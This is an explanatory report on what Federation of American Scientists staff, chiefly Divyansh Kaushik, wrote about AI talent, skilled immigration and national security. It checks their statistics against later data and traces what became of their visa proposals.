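# What Federation of American Scientists staff have written about AI and national security

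## Who at the Federation of American Scientists wrote about AI and national security, and where?

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is a nonpartisan, nonprofit science and technology policy organisation in Washington. From 2022 onwards, some of its staff wrote about artificial intelligence (AI) and national security. They asked how the United States could stay ahead of China in AI, and their proposals dealt more with people and institutions than with weapons. They argued that the country should let foreign researchers in and keep them, use government laboratories for AI work, and pay for research that makes AI systems trustworthy. Divyansh Kaushik, a computer scientist turned policy adviser, wrote most of the early pieces, often with a junior colleague, Liam Alexander. Oliver Stephenson, a geophysicist, later led the organisation's AI policy work. All three have since left.

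Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in November 1945 as the Federation of Atomic Scientists. They renamed it the next year to widen its purpose from atomic weapons to preventing global catastrophes, according to FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026). The founders believed that technically trained people have a duty to see that their inventions benefit humankind. FAS later applied that belief to its work on biological and chemical weapons, nuclear energy safety and government secrecy.

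Judging by how FAS files its publications, its work on AI grew out of two areas. Its Global Risk programme, which deals with nuclear war, pandemics and similar threats, took up AI because the technology was entering biological research, cyber operations and nuclear decision-making. The other area was ordinary science policy (research budgets, graduate students and visas), which FAS files under "Emerging Technology". Kaushik wrote one of his first two posts in each area. On 3 August 2022 he wrote about existential threats, and eight days later about the scientific workforce provisions of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American chipmaking and authorised more research spending. Everything he published on the FAS site after that carries the Emerging Technology label.

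### The writers and their posts

Kaushik earned a master's degree in 2019 and a doctorate in 2022 at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, according to the university's alumni profile *Divyansh Kaushik*. FAS describes his doctoral work as the design of reliable AI systems "that align with human values". Beacon Global Strategies, the consulting firm that later hired him, says more specifically on its staff page *Dr. Divyansh Kaushik* that he designed machine learning models that perform robustly in unseen environments, meaning they keep working when the data differ from their training data. That training is directly relevant to what he wrote at FAS about testing AI systems, but it gives him no special authority for his claims about visa law.

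Beacon dates Kaushik's fellowship at FAS to 2022–2023 and his time as Associate Director for Emerging Technologies and National Security from 2023. He had left the staff by 6 June 2024, when Beacon Global Strategies (2024) announced that he had "recently joined" as a vice president. He stayed on at FAS as a non-resident senior fellow, a title for outside experts. The Federation of American Scientists' profile page, *Divyansh Kaushik*, lists him as a former senior fellow but gives no end date.

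Alexander was a policy associate on FAS's Technology & Innovation team. He had studied philosophy, politics and economics at the University of Pennsylvania, with a concentration in emerging technology policy, and had done research on AI governance before joining FAS. FAS gives no start or end date for his post, so the best evidence of his tenure is the seven pieces listed on his profile page, the Federation of American Scientists' *Liam Alexander*, which date from 12 January to 13 November 2023. Kaushik is also credited on six of them. Alexander is not credited on any of Kaushik's visa pieces, so of the two, Kaushik was the one who covered immigration.

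The table puts the two lists together.

| Date | Title (shortened) | Kind | Listed under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August 2022 | A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats | Blog post | Kaushik |
| 11 August 2022 | CHIPS and Science Highlights | Blog post | Kaushik |
| 12 January 2023 | Science and Innovation in the 118th Congress | Report | Both |
| 12 January 2023 | 118th Congress: National Security | Report | Both |
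| 11 May 2023 | State Department Must Urgently Update the Exchange Visitor Skills List | Blog post | Kaushik |
| 11 May 2023 | How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up | Blog post | Both |
| 11 May 2023 | Visa Interview Waivers after COVID | Policy memo | Kaushik |
| 12 July 2023 | Six Policy Ideas for the National AI Strategy | Issue brief | Both |
| 18 July 2023 | FY24 NDAA AI Tracker | Bill tracker | Both |
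| 5 September 2023 | Trust Issues | Report | Both |
| 20 September 2023 | Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Energy's Role | Statement for the record | Kaushik |
| 30 October 2023 | Unlocking American Competitiveness | Report | Kaushik |
| 13 November 2023 | Tracking AI Provisions in FY 2024 Appropriations Bills | Bill tracker | Alexander |

Eleven of the thirteen pieces date from 2023, when Congress and the White House were both drafting AI policy. Kaushik's last piece as a staff member came out on 30 October, the day President Biden signed his executive order on AI.

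FAS lists nothing by any of the three writers between November 2023 and 24 March 2025, when Stephenson's first piece appeared. He had a doctorate in geophysics from the California Institute of Technology, where he applied deep learning to disaster response, and he had advised on science and technology policy on Capitol Hill. His title was Associate Director for Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Policy, and he still held it in May 2026, when FAS credited him in *Converging Risks*. His last listed piece is from 11 June 2026. FAS now lists him as the former associate director on his profile page, *Oliver Stephenson*.

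Stephenson's seven listed pieces cover different topics from the earlier work. They include a long report on errors and bias in face recognition, a policy agenda for trust and fairness, and a proposal for a national AI laboratory at the Department of Commerce. None of the titles is about visas. FAS did continue to address talent, holding a Capitol Hill briefing on the loss of American scientists, titled *Make America Great for Science* (2025), on 22 July 2025. Still, because the two periods are sixteen months apart and the people and topics changed, it makes more sense to treat them as separate bodies of work than as one long campaign.

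### Where the work came out

Most of this writing is on the FAS website. The two trackers there mainly record legislation. One follows AI proposals in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, and the other follows AI provisions in the bills that fund the government. The writers make recommendations in the reports and issue briefs.

A second outlet was the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy. Its author page for Divyansh Kaushik lists three papers. The first, from 14 January 2022, is about grants for training graduate students and predates his first FAS post by almost seven months. The other two are about visas. They are *Renew Visas at Home*, from 14 December 2022, and the interview waiver paper of 11 May 2023, which FAS published on the same day. *Renew Visas at Home* is not in the list on the FAS site.

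The writers also addressed the government directly. In September 2023, Kaushik sent the Senate a statement for the record (a written submission from someone who does not appear as a witness) about the Department of Energy. Stephenson's first FAS piece was a public comment (a formal reply to a government request for views) on how to secure American leadership in AI. According to FAS, Kaushik's unpublished work included lobbying on Capitol Hill on defence, science and immigration, and helping to set up the Congressional Graduate Research and Development Caucus.

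Kaushik's press work is harder to establish. FAS calls him a frequent contributor to National Defense Magazine, The Dispatch, Daily Caller and Forbes. The Institute for Progress lists the same four outlets in the same words, so the two biographies count as one piece of evidence. The Narotam Sekhsaria Foundation, a scholarship fund that supported his master's degree, lists the Washington Post, Wall Street Journal, Boston Globe, Reuters and Bloomberg in *Divyansh Kaushik*. It describes him as a source of expert comment for those outlets, not as a writer for them.

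One opinion piece survives from before his time at FAS, a first-person essay that the Pittsburgh news site PublicSource ran with his photograph around the time of Biden's election. He mainly argues that the United States must make "full-throttled efforts" to attract talented people if it wants to keep leading the world in research. He cites the immigrants among the founders and top executives of billion-dollar American startups, and a Gallup poll in which more Americans wanted immigration to increase than at any time in over 50 years. He does not mention China in that part of the argument. He seems to have argued for foreign talent first and adopted the language of national security once he was working in Washington.

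### Whose view is it?

FAS also publishes proposals by people who do not work for it. Many come through the Day One Project, its programme for turning outside experts' ideas into short policy memos that an administration or Congress could act on. An outsider's memo shows what its author wants and that FAS thought the idea worth publishing, but it is not evidence of what FAS staff have argued. Staff also write Day One memos, such as Stephenson's February 2026 proposal for a national AI laboratory, so the byline is the only reliable way to tell whether a memo is by staff.

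The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from advanced technology, paid for *Converging Risks* and the workshops behind it, which more than 300 people attended. FAS discloses this at the front of the report and adds that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of funders or participants. This disclosure is good practice, but readers should also know that the funder has a strong position on the subject.

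Kaushik's affiliation is the most confusing because he changed employers and kept writing about the same subjects. He submitted the 2023 Senate statement under his FAS title. On 12 September 2024, he was an invited witness at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, which the committee printed as *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2024). The title page of *Written Testimony of Dr. Divyansh Kaushik* gives his affiliation as Senior Fellow, American Policy Ventures, a separate policy group where he held a non-resident post. The journal American Affairs uses the same affiliation for his article on skilled immigration, on its author page *Divyansh Kaushik*.

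Beacon, a consulting firm, had announced his appointment three months before he testified for American Policy Ventures. The title page accurately lists his fellowship, but a senator who read only that page would not have learned that he also worked for a firm with corporate clients, and the hearing was about federal spending on computing and AI. Neither the testimony nor the article is an FAS document, though both are close to what he wrote at FAS.

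### What Kaushik has argued since

By mid-2025 Kaushik was speaking in public about chips, a subject that only one of his twelve FAS titles, the 2022 workforce post, takes up. On 15 July 2025 he appeared as a Beacon vice president at *Countering Communist Cyborgs* (2025), a Hudson Institute panel on China's AI and robotics. That week Trump administration officials had said they would let Nvidia sell its H20 AI chip to China in return for looser Chinese restrictions on rare earths. Kaushik opposed this, Export Compliance Daily reported in *US Approvals of H20 Chips Seen as Hurting Export Control Talks* (2025). Washington had spent years urging the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and he thought it would lose credibility with them if it bargained away its own controls in trade talks. The White House AI adviser, David Sacks, and the Treasury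 Secretary, Scott Bessent, had defended the sales by saying that the H20 was not state of the art and that China might already have its equal. Kaushik replied that 2,700 of the chips are enough to "gain supercomputer performance", and that the controls were meant to deny China "an ecosystem" as well as the best models.

The point about allies is the stronger of the two because it holds even if Sacks and Bessent were right about the hardware. The figure of 2,700 chips depends on what counts as a supercomputer, which he didn't define in the quoted remarks.

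There is little evidence of Divyansh Kaushik's views on open models, which anyone can download and run. TBPN's *National security advisor Divyansh Kaushik on AI diffusion to the Gulf* (2025) is a paraphrased digest of a June 2025 interview. According to the digest, he wanted the United States to flood "geopolitical swing states" with American open-source AI. He has also continued to talk about immigration. In *Tech Bros vs MAGA*, the podcast ChinaTalk interviewed him as a Beacon vice president about the dispute among Donald Trump's supporters over the H-1B, the main temporary US visa for skilled workers.

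His employer, Beacon, is paid to help companies deal with the rules he comments on. Beacon says it helps companies "achieve their business objectives around the world", and the Narotam Sekhsaria Foundation says that he advises technology companies and startups on national security questions about AI and semiconductors. In January 2026 the firm opened a practice devoted to export controls and industrial strategy, according to BriefGlance's *Beacon Global Taps Ex-Officials for New Tech Export Control Practice* (2026). His remarks on the H20 went against Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, which suggests he isn't simply speaking for industry. But a ban that hurts one company can help another, and without Beacon's client list an outsider can't tell whether its clients would benefit.

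## Why did they say American security depends on foreign AI researchers, and does the evidence agree?

Kaushik told the Senate in 2024 that China produces four times as many bachelor's graduates in science and engineering as the United States, and twice as many PhDs. With a quarter of China's population, the United States can't match those totals, but it can recruit from the whole world, which China finds much harder. Kaushik called this ability to attract talent "an asymmetric advantage" and said that national security depended on it.

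The idea was already in circulation. Zwetsloot (2021), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, headed one section "Immigration Is America's Key Asymmetric Talent Advantage". FAS published only parts of the argument. The fullest version, *Reforming Skilled Immigration for an Era of Great Power Competition*, appeared in American Affairs in the winter of 2024, after Kaushik had left the FAS staff. Kaushik wrote it with Connor O'Brien, who works on skilled immigration at the Economic Innovation Group, according to the American Affairs author page *Connor O'Brien*.

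Congress had put billions into chip factories and other strategic industries, and the Biden administration had restricted technology exports to China. Kaushik and O'Brien also argue that these policies only partly solve the problem. An export ban hurts a rival only while American firms own technology that the rival needs, and those firms need skilled people to keep producing it.

China's fourfold lead in bachelor's degrees is roughly parity per person, because its population is about four times as large, and the United States awards more doctorates per person. Totals probably matter more than rates in a military rivalry, so this doesn't defeat the argument. People on temporary visas earned 59% of US doctorates in computer science in 2021, according to Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech*. Without them, China's lead in doctorates would be wider than two to one.

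Clemens, Neufeld and Nice (2025) estimated that if American universities produced a third fewer foreign science and engineering graduates for a sustained period, the country's PhD-level workforce in those fields would shrink by over 11%. This is a scenario, not a forecast. The Institute for Progress, which hosts the paper, also published Kaushik's visa proposals. Still, the estimate supports the basic claim that American research depends on foreigners.

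### Skill that travels with people

Kaushik and O'Brien argue that reading a rival country's papers and patents isn't enough, because expertise includes tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't fully write down. A factory engineer who has seen thousands of mistakes develops a sense of what is about to go wrong, and colleagues learn it by working alongside the engineer. This is why the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC sends American engineers to shadow their counterparts abroad before it invests in the United States.

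They offer three main historical cases. After 1868, Japan's Meiji government hired thousands of foreign experts, paid some of them more than the prime minister, and gradually handed the factories they ran to Japanese managers. In the mid-1980s, Taiwan recruited Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments. He founded TSMC and brought other American-trained engineers with him. At the end of the Second World War, the United States resettled thousands of German scientists and their families through Operation Paperclip, and a separate operation, FIAT, collected German technical documents.

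Paperclip is the best of the three examples because it can be compared with FIAT, which also drew on defeated Germany at about the same time. Paperclip took people and supplied the core of the postwar American aerospace industry, while FIAT took documents and produced almost nothing of value. Kaushik and O'Brien take that judgment of FIAT from a magazine essay, so it would be worth checking against a proper history. Japan is a less clear example because its government also spent heavily on translating technical manuals, the kind of written knowledge that the theory treats as less important.

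Taiwan's success was partly an American loss, since the United States had trained Chang and then let him go. Kaushik and O'Brien concede that neither the Japanese nor the Taiwanese case is immigration policy in today's sense. The cases are also hard to apply to AI, because Japan and Taiwan were catching up with foreign leaders, whereas the United States led in AI and many of its foreign researchers trained there as graduate students. This suggests that tacit knowledge is a better argument for keeping graduates than for recruiting experts. Yang Zhilin, for instance, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, returned to China and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

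### The 59% figure

The main statistic in Kaushik's writing on AI appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking American Competitiveness* (October 2023). Kaushik wrote that 59% of top-tier AI researchers work in the United States and that "only 20% of them" took their first degree there. Read literally, this means that four out of five top-tier researchers in the United States took their first degree in another country.

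That misstates the survey, the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, first published in 2020. The tracker sampled 675 researchers with papers accepted at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and used the country of each person's first degree as a rough guide to origin. Matt Sheehan, who worked on the tracker, revisited the data in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. According to the paper, the American-educated share was 20% of the whole sample and 31% of the researchers working in the United States.

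Fifty-nine per cent of the 675 researchers is about 398 people. Of those, 31%, or about 123, had an American first degree, whereas Kaushik's wording implies about 80. These counts are approximate. The same method gives about 107 people with Chinese first degrees, but Sheehan and Zhuang counted exactly 100, perhaps because some records were incomplete.

A separate page from the tracker's makers, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, supports the 31% figure. It says researchers of American and Chinese origin together made up 58% of top-tier talent in US institutions in 2019, which matches the sum of Carnegie's 31% and 27%. Replacing the 31% with Kaushik's 20% would give a total of 47%.

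So about 69% of the top-tier researchers in America had studied abroad first, not 80%. The lower figure still clearly supports the argument. Kaushik's 2024 testimony to senators dropped the words "of them", so the sentence could be read correctly. By then the bigger problem was that the figure was out of date. It came from a 2019 conference, and the tracker already had results for 2022.

### Where top researchers work now

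At NeurIPS 2022, the US share of top-tier researchers was 42%, down from 59%, and China's was 28%, up from 11%. The argument relies on America's power to attract people from everywhere, but according to MacroPolo, 75% of the top-tier researchers at American institutions were by then of American origin or from China, its rival. The share from all other countries had therefore fallen from 42% to 25%.

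Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 Chinese researchers in the 2019 sample who were already in America, and found 87 still at US institutions in 2025. Ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities and three to other countries. This is strong evidence that America can keep researchers, even through a pandemic, visa delays and a series of espionage prosecutions. But all 100 were in the country by 2019, so the result doesn't show whether younger researchers still want to come. Sheehan and Zhuang suspected that fewer did. Losing the ten who returned to China also mattered more than losing ten typical researchers, because Yang was one of them.

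The 2026 data support that suspicion. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, on 23 September 2026. According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, the study found that the US share of top researchers fell from 46.4% to 34.2% between 2022 and 2025, while China's rose from 27.1% to 40.6%. The old tracker shows the same trend, but the two sets of numbers can't be combined into one series because the new study's US figure for 2022 is over four points higher.

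| Year | Working in the US | Working in China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59% | 11% | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| 2022 | 42% | 28% | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| 2022 | 46.4% | 27.1% | The Information |
| 2025 | 34.2% | 40.6% | The Information |

China has done this mostly by keeping its own graduates. An analysis of NeurIPS 2025, reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, found that nearly 70% of researchers with a Chinese first degree were in China that year. Sheehan and Zhuang's figure for 2019 was 37%. According to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma sees both a push and a pull behind the change, with China's "formidable" AI industry as part of the pull. Visa data are consistent with a push. Caixin's *U.S. Student Visas for Chinese and Indian Nationals Plummet Under Trump* (2026) reported that the State Department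 issued over a third fewer student visas to Chinese applicants in the summer of 2025.

China is still bad at attracting foreigners, despite generous grants and a new visa for scientists. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Kaushik was right that America has an advantage in attracting foreign researchers that China can't copy, but it matters less each year if most of China's best graduates never leave.

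DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model startled American firms in January 2025, is the usual example. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Johnston and Zegart, 2025) found that over half of its researchers had trained entirely in China. Only 24% had any American ties, and most of those had spent just one year in the United States. Brookings overstates this when it calls the team "entirely educated in China", but the figures do suggest that DeepSeek needed little, if any, tacit knowledge from American laboratories.

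Johnston and Zegart conclude from this, much as Kaushik does, that export controls are necessary but not sufficient and that the United States must compete harder for people. The Brookings commentary calls imported talent "a short-term workaround" and recommends reforming how American schools teach and reward mathematics. These proposals aren't really alternatives, because a visa can bring in a researcher within a year, but only if the researcher applies, while school reform takes a generation to produce one.

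### Does China lead in 37 of 44 technologies?

To show how urgent the problem was, Kaushik (2023) said in the written statement to the Senate, *Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Energy's Role*, that China "now leads in 37 out of 44 critical technology areas". The number is accurate and comes from ASPI (2023), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a government-backed think tank. The American Affairs article cites the same report but gives the number as 33, which looks like a slip. The report's count was also out of date by the time the article appeared, because an August 2024 update had China ahead in 57 of 64, according to Information Age's *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research*.

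The main weakness in Kaushik's statement is the word "leads." ASPI ranks countries in each technology by how many of the most-cited 10% of research papers over five years they produced. The 2023 edition drew on 2.2 million papers, according to IEEE ComSoc's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker finds China ahead in 37 of 44 technologies* (2023). ASPI acknowledged that a widely cited paper doesn't always become a working technology, but Kaushik didn't mention this in the statement.

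China now leads in 69 of 74 fields, based on papers from 2021 to 2025, according to The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2026). It newly overtook the United States in three of them, including natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, which produced chatbots. Yet Ma and Yang, writing six months later, describe a pattern in which an American lab releases the most advanced model and a Chinese one follows close behind. ASPI's count is good evidence that China has a huge and improving research base, which is the part of Kaushik's argument that needed support. The count doesn't show that China has the better technology in those 69 fields, because a country can lead in papers without leading in products.

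### Spies among the students

One objection is that some of the people America attracts may be working for Beijing. Senator John Barrasso, the senior Republican on the energy committee, raised the danger to the national laboratories at the 2023 hearing (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Barrasso*, 2023). Kaushik also took the threat seriously, and much of the 2024 testimony is about research security, meaning measures to stop foreign governments from exploiting open research. Kaushik cited a 2017 Chinese law that obliges citizens to help the intelligence services, and counted at least 60 papers that year by laboratory researchers and scientists at Chinese universities with defence ties.

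Kaushik wanted policy to target only the few people who pose a threat, with "a scalpel" and not "a sledgehammer", and argued that a blanket ban on employing people from particular countries would damage the security it was supposed to protect. Kaushik quoted Bill Evanina, a former counterintelligence chief, who had said that the country admitted about 350,000 Chinese students a year and that 99.9% of them were legitimate. Kaushik concluded that policy should aim only at the remaining "1 in 1000", which by Evanina's figures would be about 350 people a year.

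Evanina gave the percentage in a remark to the press, and it reads like a figure of speech. Nobody has measured the actual rate. "We cannot know what percentage of people are doing economic espionage," says one person quoted in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the 2017 law. If Beijing can compel any citizen to cooperate, a student who is harmless today might not be next year, so there is no fixed list of 350 bad actors.

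Kaushik named Presidential Proclamation 10043 as one of the "precision tools" for reaching this small group. The proclamation, which President Trump issued in May 2020, denies student and exchange visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to any institution that "implements or supports" China's military-civil fusion strategy, the policy of putting civilian technology to military use. It does not define "implements or supports". In *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021) assumed that officials would apply it mainly to graduates of eleven Chinese universities. They estimated, with low confidence, that it would block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, including those deterred from applying. This is 16% to 27% of the Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science and engineering each year.

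By Kaushik's own ratio of one threat per thousand students, the proclamation is imprecise. About 34,500 Chinese students were starting American graduate degrees of all kinds each year, which would include about 34 threats. The proclamation blocks roughly 90 to 145 times that many people. Even if all 34 came from the eleven universities, about 99 of every 100 people it kept out would be no threat by Kaushik's standard. It has also shut out the kind of researcher the talent argument is about keeping. The PIE News reported that a fifth-year PhD student working on AI in transportation went home to see family and couldn't get a visa to return.

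A footnote to the testimony contains the material for a better defence of the proclamation. Seven of the eleven universities are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", and nearly three-quarters of the university graduates recruited by China's state-owned defence companies come from those seven. One could argue from this that America training a future weapons engineer is a greater danger than a student stealing something. That might justify excluding a few thousand people a year, but it is a different argument from the one about 350 spies, and Kaushik didn't make it.

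The proclamation does look narrow compared with what came later. Guerra (2025), in *How will revoking Chinese student visas actually work?*, called it "relatively precise" and estimated that the visa revocations announced in May 2025 could reach more than 150,000 students. Guerra also recalled the China Initiative, a Justice Department drive against spying that ran from 2018 to 2022, in which only a quarter of the 148 people charged were convicted. The initiative also discouraged many people who were never suspects. The central concern of *Caught in the Crossfire*, a 2022 study of Chinese-American scientists, was a "chilling effect" on the supply and retention of researchers from China.

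FAS has since published a sharper criticism of the targeted approach, in a memo on protecting American science by a former White House research security official. The memo, which is on the same page as Federation of American Scientists' *Closing the Strategic Capital Gap*, deals with NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum on foreign ties among federally funded researchers that Kaushik had praised alongside the proclamation. The official points out that when an agency turns a researcher down over such ties, the researcher still has the idea and now has a reason to take it elsewhere. The memo's example is Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The United States deported him in the 1950s as a suspected communist sympathiser, and he went on to build China's ballistic missile programme.

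## Which visa rules did they want changed, and what happened to those rules?

Few researchers leave the United States the way Qian did. Others leave because a permit expires before they can get the next one, or because they want to. Kaushik and O'Brien wrote in American Affairs that nearly 60% of international graduates eventually leave, and Kaushik's visa proposals were mostly attempts to lower that share.

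### From student visa to green card

A foreign AI researcher usually arrives on an F-1 student visa. After graduating, they can work for a year, or three years in science and engineering, under Optional Practical Training. To stay longer, they need an employer to obtain an H-1B visa for them and then, in most cases, to sponsor them for a green card (permanent residence). Neufeld, who runs immigration policy at the Institute for Progress and has written with Kaushik, gave a congressional committee figures for each step in *Written Testimony of Jeremy Neufeld* (2026). Of foreign science and engineering graduates, 64% enter the training scheme and 52% of those later get an H-1B, so about a third of graduates get an H-1B this way.

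The H-1B step depends heavily on luck. In 2025 employers entered more than 358,000 registrations in a lottery for 85,000 places, so the odds were about 24%. At those odds, someone who entered three times would have a 56% chance of winning at least once. People with American graduate degrees do somewhat better because they get a second draw. Universities are exempt from the cap on places, so some researchers stay in academic jobs to keep a visa. Only 7% of foreign-born PhDs do research at startups, compared with 16% of American-born ones. H-1B holders who lose their jobs often have to leave the country quickly.

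The green card is the slowest step. The law provides 140,000 employment-based cards a year, and fewer than half go to workers, because spouses and children count towards the total. People born in any one country can receive at most 7% of the cards, so Indians wait for decades. According to a study Neufeld cites, each extra year of waiting lowers the share of new PhDs who stay in the United States by more than five percentage points.

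### What Biden's order required

Kaushik's analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, *Unlocking American Competitiveness*, reviews each visa provision in the 2023 AI executive order, estimates how many people it could help, and adds some of Kaushik's own ideas.

The order's text (Federal Register, 2023) is weaker than parts of Kaushik's analysis suggest. Kaushik wrote of a "directive to revamp the skills list" for J-1 exchange visitors, but Biden only told the State Department to "consider" updating it. The order uses the same verb for student visa renewal. Kaushik was more careful about Schedule A, the list of shortage occupations, writing that the order only called for a request for information.

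| Proposal | What the order required | Figure in the analysis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa renewal inside the US for students and scholars | Consider a new rule | Almost 450,000 students | Pilot in 2024, for H-1B holders only |
| H-1B modernisation | Continue with a rule already under way | Over 500,000 visa holders | Final rule in December 2024 |
| New J-1 skills list | Consider an update | Nearly 37,000 scholars' visas in 2022 | Adopted in December 2024 |
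| Schedule A update | Ask the public for information | Skips a test that takes 300 days | List still unchanged in late 2024 |
| Clearer criteria for extraordinary-ability visas | Review, and change if necessary | None | More use of the O-1 visa under Biden |
| Indefinite interview waivers | Nothing specific; Kaushik's suggestion | Nearly half of 2022 visas | Extended in 2023, cut back in 2025 |
| Parole for elite AI researchers | Nothing specific; Kaushik's suggestion | None | No sign of adoption |
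| Recapture of unused green cards | Nothing specific; Kaushik's suggestion | "Hypothetical" 300,000 cards | No sign of adoption |

The 450,000 and 500,000 figures are upper bounds. The 450,000 is roughly every foreign student in science and engineering, including graduates in the training scheme, but students whose visas have expired need to renew them only if they travel abroad and want to return. The 500,000 is everyone who holds an H-1B, while the analysis lists 206,002 new and continuing H-1Bs issued in the previous year. For J-1 visas, Kaushik claimed only that an update would help "thousands". Chinese and Indian scholars received nearly 40% of those 37,000 visas, or just under 15,000.

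President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). This cancelled the order's instructions to agencies but didn't undo rules they had already finished. It also removed the main pressure on agencies to act on the proposals that still needed work.

### The J-1 list

The new J-1 skills list is the clearest success. Some J-1 scholars must spend two years in their home country before they can apply for a green card or certain other visas. One reason this rule can apply is that the list names their country as needing their expertise. Kaushik asked for an update in May 2023, when the previous list was 14 years old.

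The State Department chose countries by income in its *Public Notice of Revised Exchange Visitor Skills List* (2024). Countries with output per person below $7,500 stay on the list, while those between $7,500 and $15,000 stay only if they are small or have lost many people to emigration. China came off the list, as Bloomberg Government's *Exchange Visa Skills List Updated with Eye on Foreign Talent* (2024) reported, and so did India. The State Department's *Exchange Visitor Skills List* confirms that the change was retroactive and freed scholars who were already in the country under the old list.

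The department did not change the list of skills, which still includes AI. A researcher from a country that remained on the list can therefore still face the two-year rule, as can anyone whose own government or the US government paid for the visit. Biden had also asked officials to consider criteria based on skills "critical to the United States", but they based the new list on the needs of foreign countries, which is the criterion in the statute. The reform helped Chinese and Indian AI researchers because their countries had grown richer.

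### Renewals, interviews and length of stay

Until 2004, many temporary workers could renew their visas by post without leaving the United States. That ended after Congress required fingerprints from applicants, which the State Department found easier to collect at its consulates abroad. The Institute for Progress' *Renew Visas at Home* (2022), which Kaushik co-wrote, argued that this reason no longer applied, because the government can now take fingerprints almost anywhere and often has them on file already. The paper recommended restoring the old service and opening it to students and exchange visitors, who had never been eligible. About 95,000 people renewed at home in 2004, which is a more realistic guide to the annual caseload than 450,000.

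Two months later, the State Department was planning a pilot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Avoiding Visa Bottlenecks Abroad* (2023). The timing suggests the paper may have influenced the plan, but its influence may have been small, since an advisory committee had recommended the same thing in 2008. Biden's order didn't start the pilot, because it came eight months after the plan. Officials published the details in December 2023, and EY explained to its clients that only some H-1B holders qualified.

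The pilot ran in 2024 and had not become permanent by May 2025, when members of Congress from both parties wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. In their letter (Office of Raja Krishnamoorthi, 2025), they called the pilot a success and asked him to extend it to six classes of visa. The six did not include student or exchange visas, so the request left out the 450,000 students in Kaushik's analysis.

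The proposal to extend interview waivers made more progress, but the government later reversed the waivers. During the pandemic, the State Department let many low-risk applicants skip the consular interview, including people renewing a visa that had expired within the past 48 months. Neufeld, Nice and Kaushik (2023) reported in *Visa Interview Waivers after COVID* that 48% of the temporary visas issued in 2022 involved no interview. They wanted the waivers to continue until 80% of applicants in the main work and study categories could get an interview within three weeks. In an October analysis, Kaushik asked for an indefinite extension. The next month, FAS helped lead a coalition letter with 66 signatories, according to the Niskanen Center (2023). In December, the department kept the 48-month window.

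The Trump administration cut the window for interview waivers to 12 months on 18 February 2025, according to Zaman's *Updates to Eligibility for Interview Waiver Applications at U.S. Consulates*. In July it limited waivers to fewer visa types and ended age-based waivers, according to Esterline's *Interviewing babies* (2025).

The 48% covers everyone on a temporary visa, including tourists, so we can infer little from it about AI researchers. Many of them probably couldn't have used a waiver. Neufeld and colleagues note that applicants who need a special security clearance are ineligible, and *Renew Visas at Home* explains that students in sensitive technical fields often need one. Waivers would have helped those students mainly by freeing up interview slots, which is still a benefit because some student and worker applicants were waiting more than 300 days in early 2025.

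In July 2026, the government moved further in the opposite direction. Chiacu (2026) reported in *US to change visa regulations for foreign students, journalists* that a new rule gives student and exchange visas a fixed term. Previously, foreign students could stay for as long as their course lasted. The limit is now four years, and a student who needs longer must apply to the immigration service and pass new checks, according to SKNVibes' *US overhauls visa rules, imposes time limits on students and foreign media* (2026). Most doctorates take more than four years, so the rule adds paperwork for the students whose paperwork Kaushik had hoped to reduce.

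Kraus (2025), in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, cites a survey of international students who planned to finish a PhD and stay in America. When such a rule was still a proposal, 18% said they would definitely not have chosen America under it, and another 31% said they probably would not have. People don't always do what they say they would, but even half that effect would be large.

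### H-1B workers and wages

The H-1B rule that Biden ordered officials to continue developing became final in December 2024. Kaushik had hoped it would make renewals more predictable, help company founders and stop employers from entering the same person in the lottery several times. The rule kept the cap and the lottery, so it didn't settle the main dispute about the programme.

Ron Hira, a political scientist at Howard University, has argued for years that employers use the H-1B to hire foreigners for less than they would pay Americans. The visa ties workers to their employer, which makes it hard for them to leave for better pay. If Hira is right, the programme holds down wages in the occupations that Kaushik wanted more people to enter.

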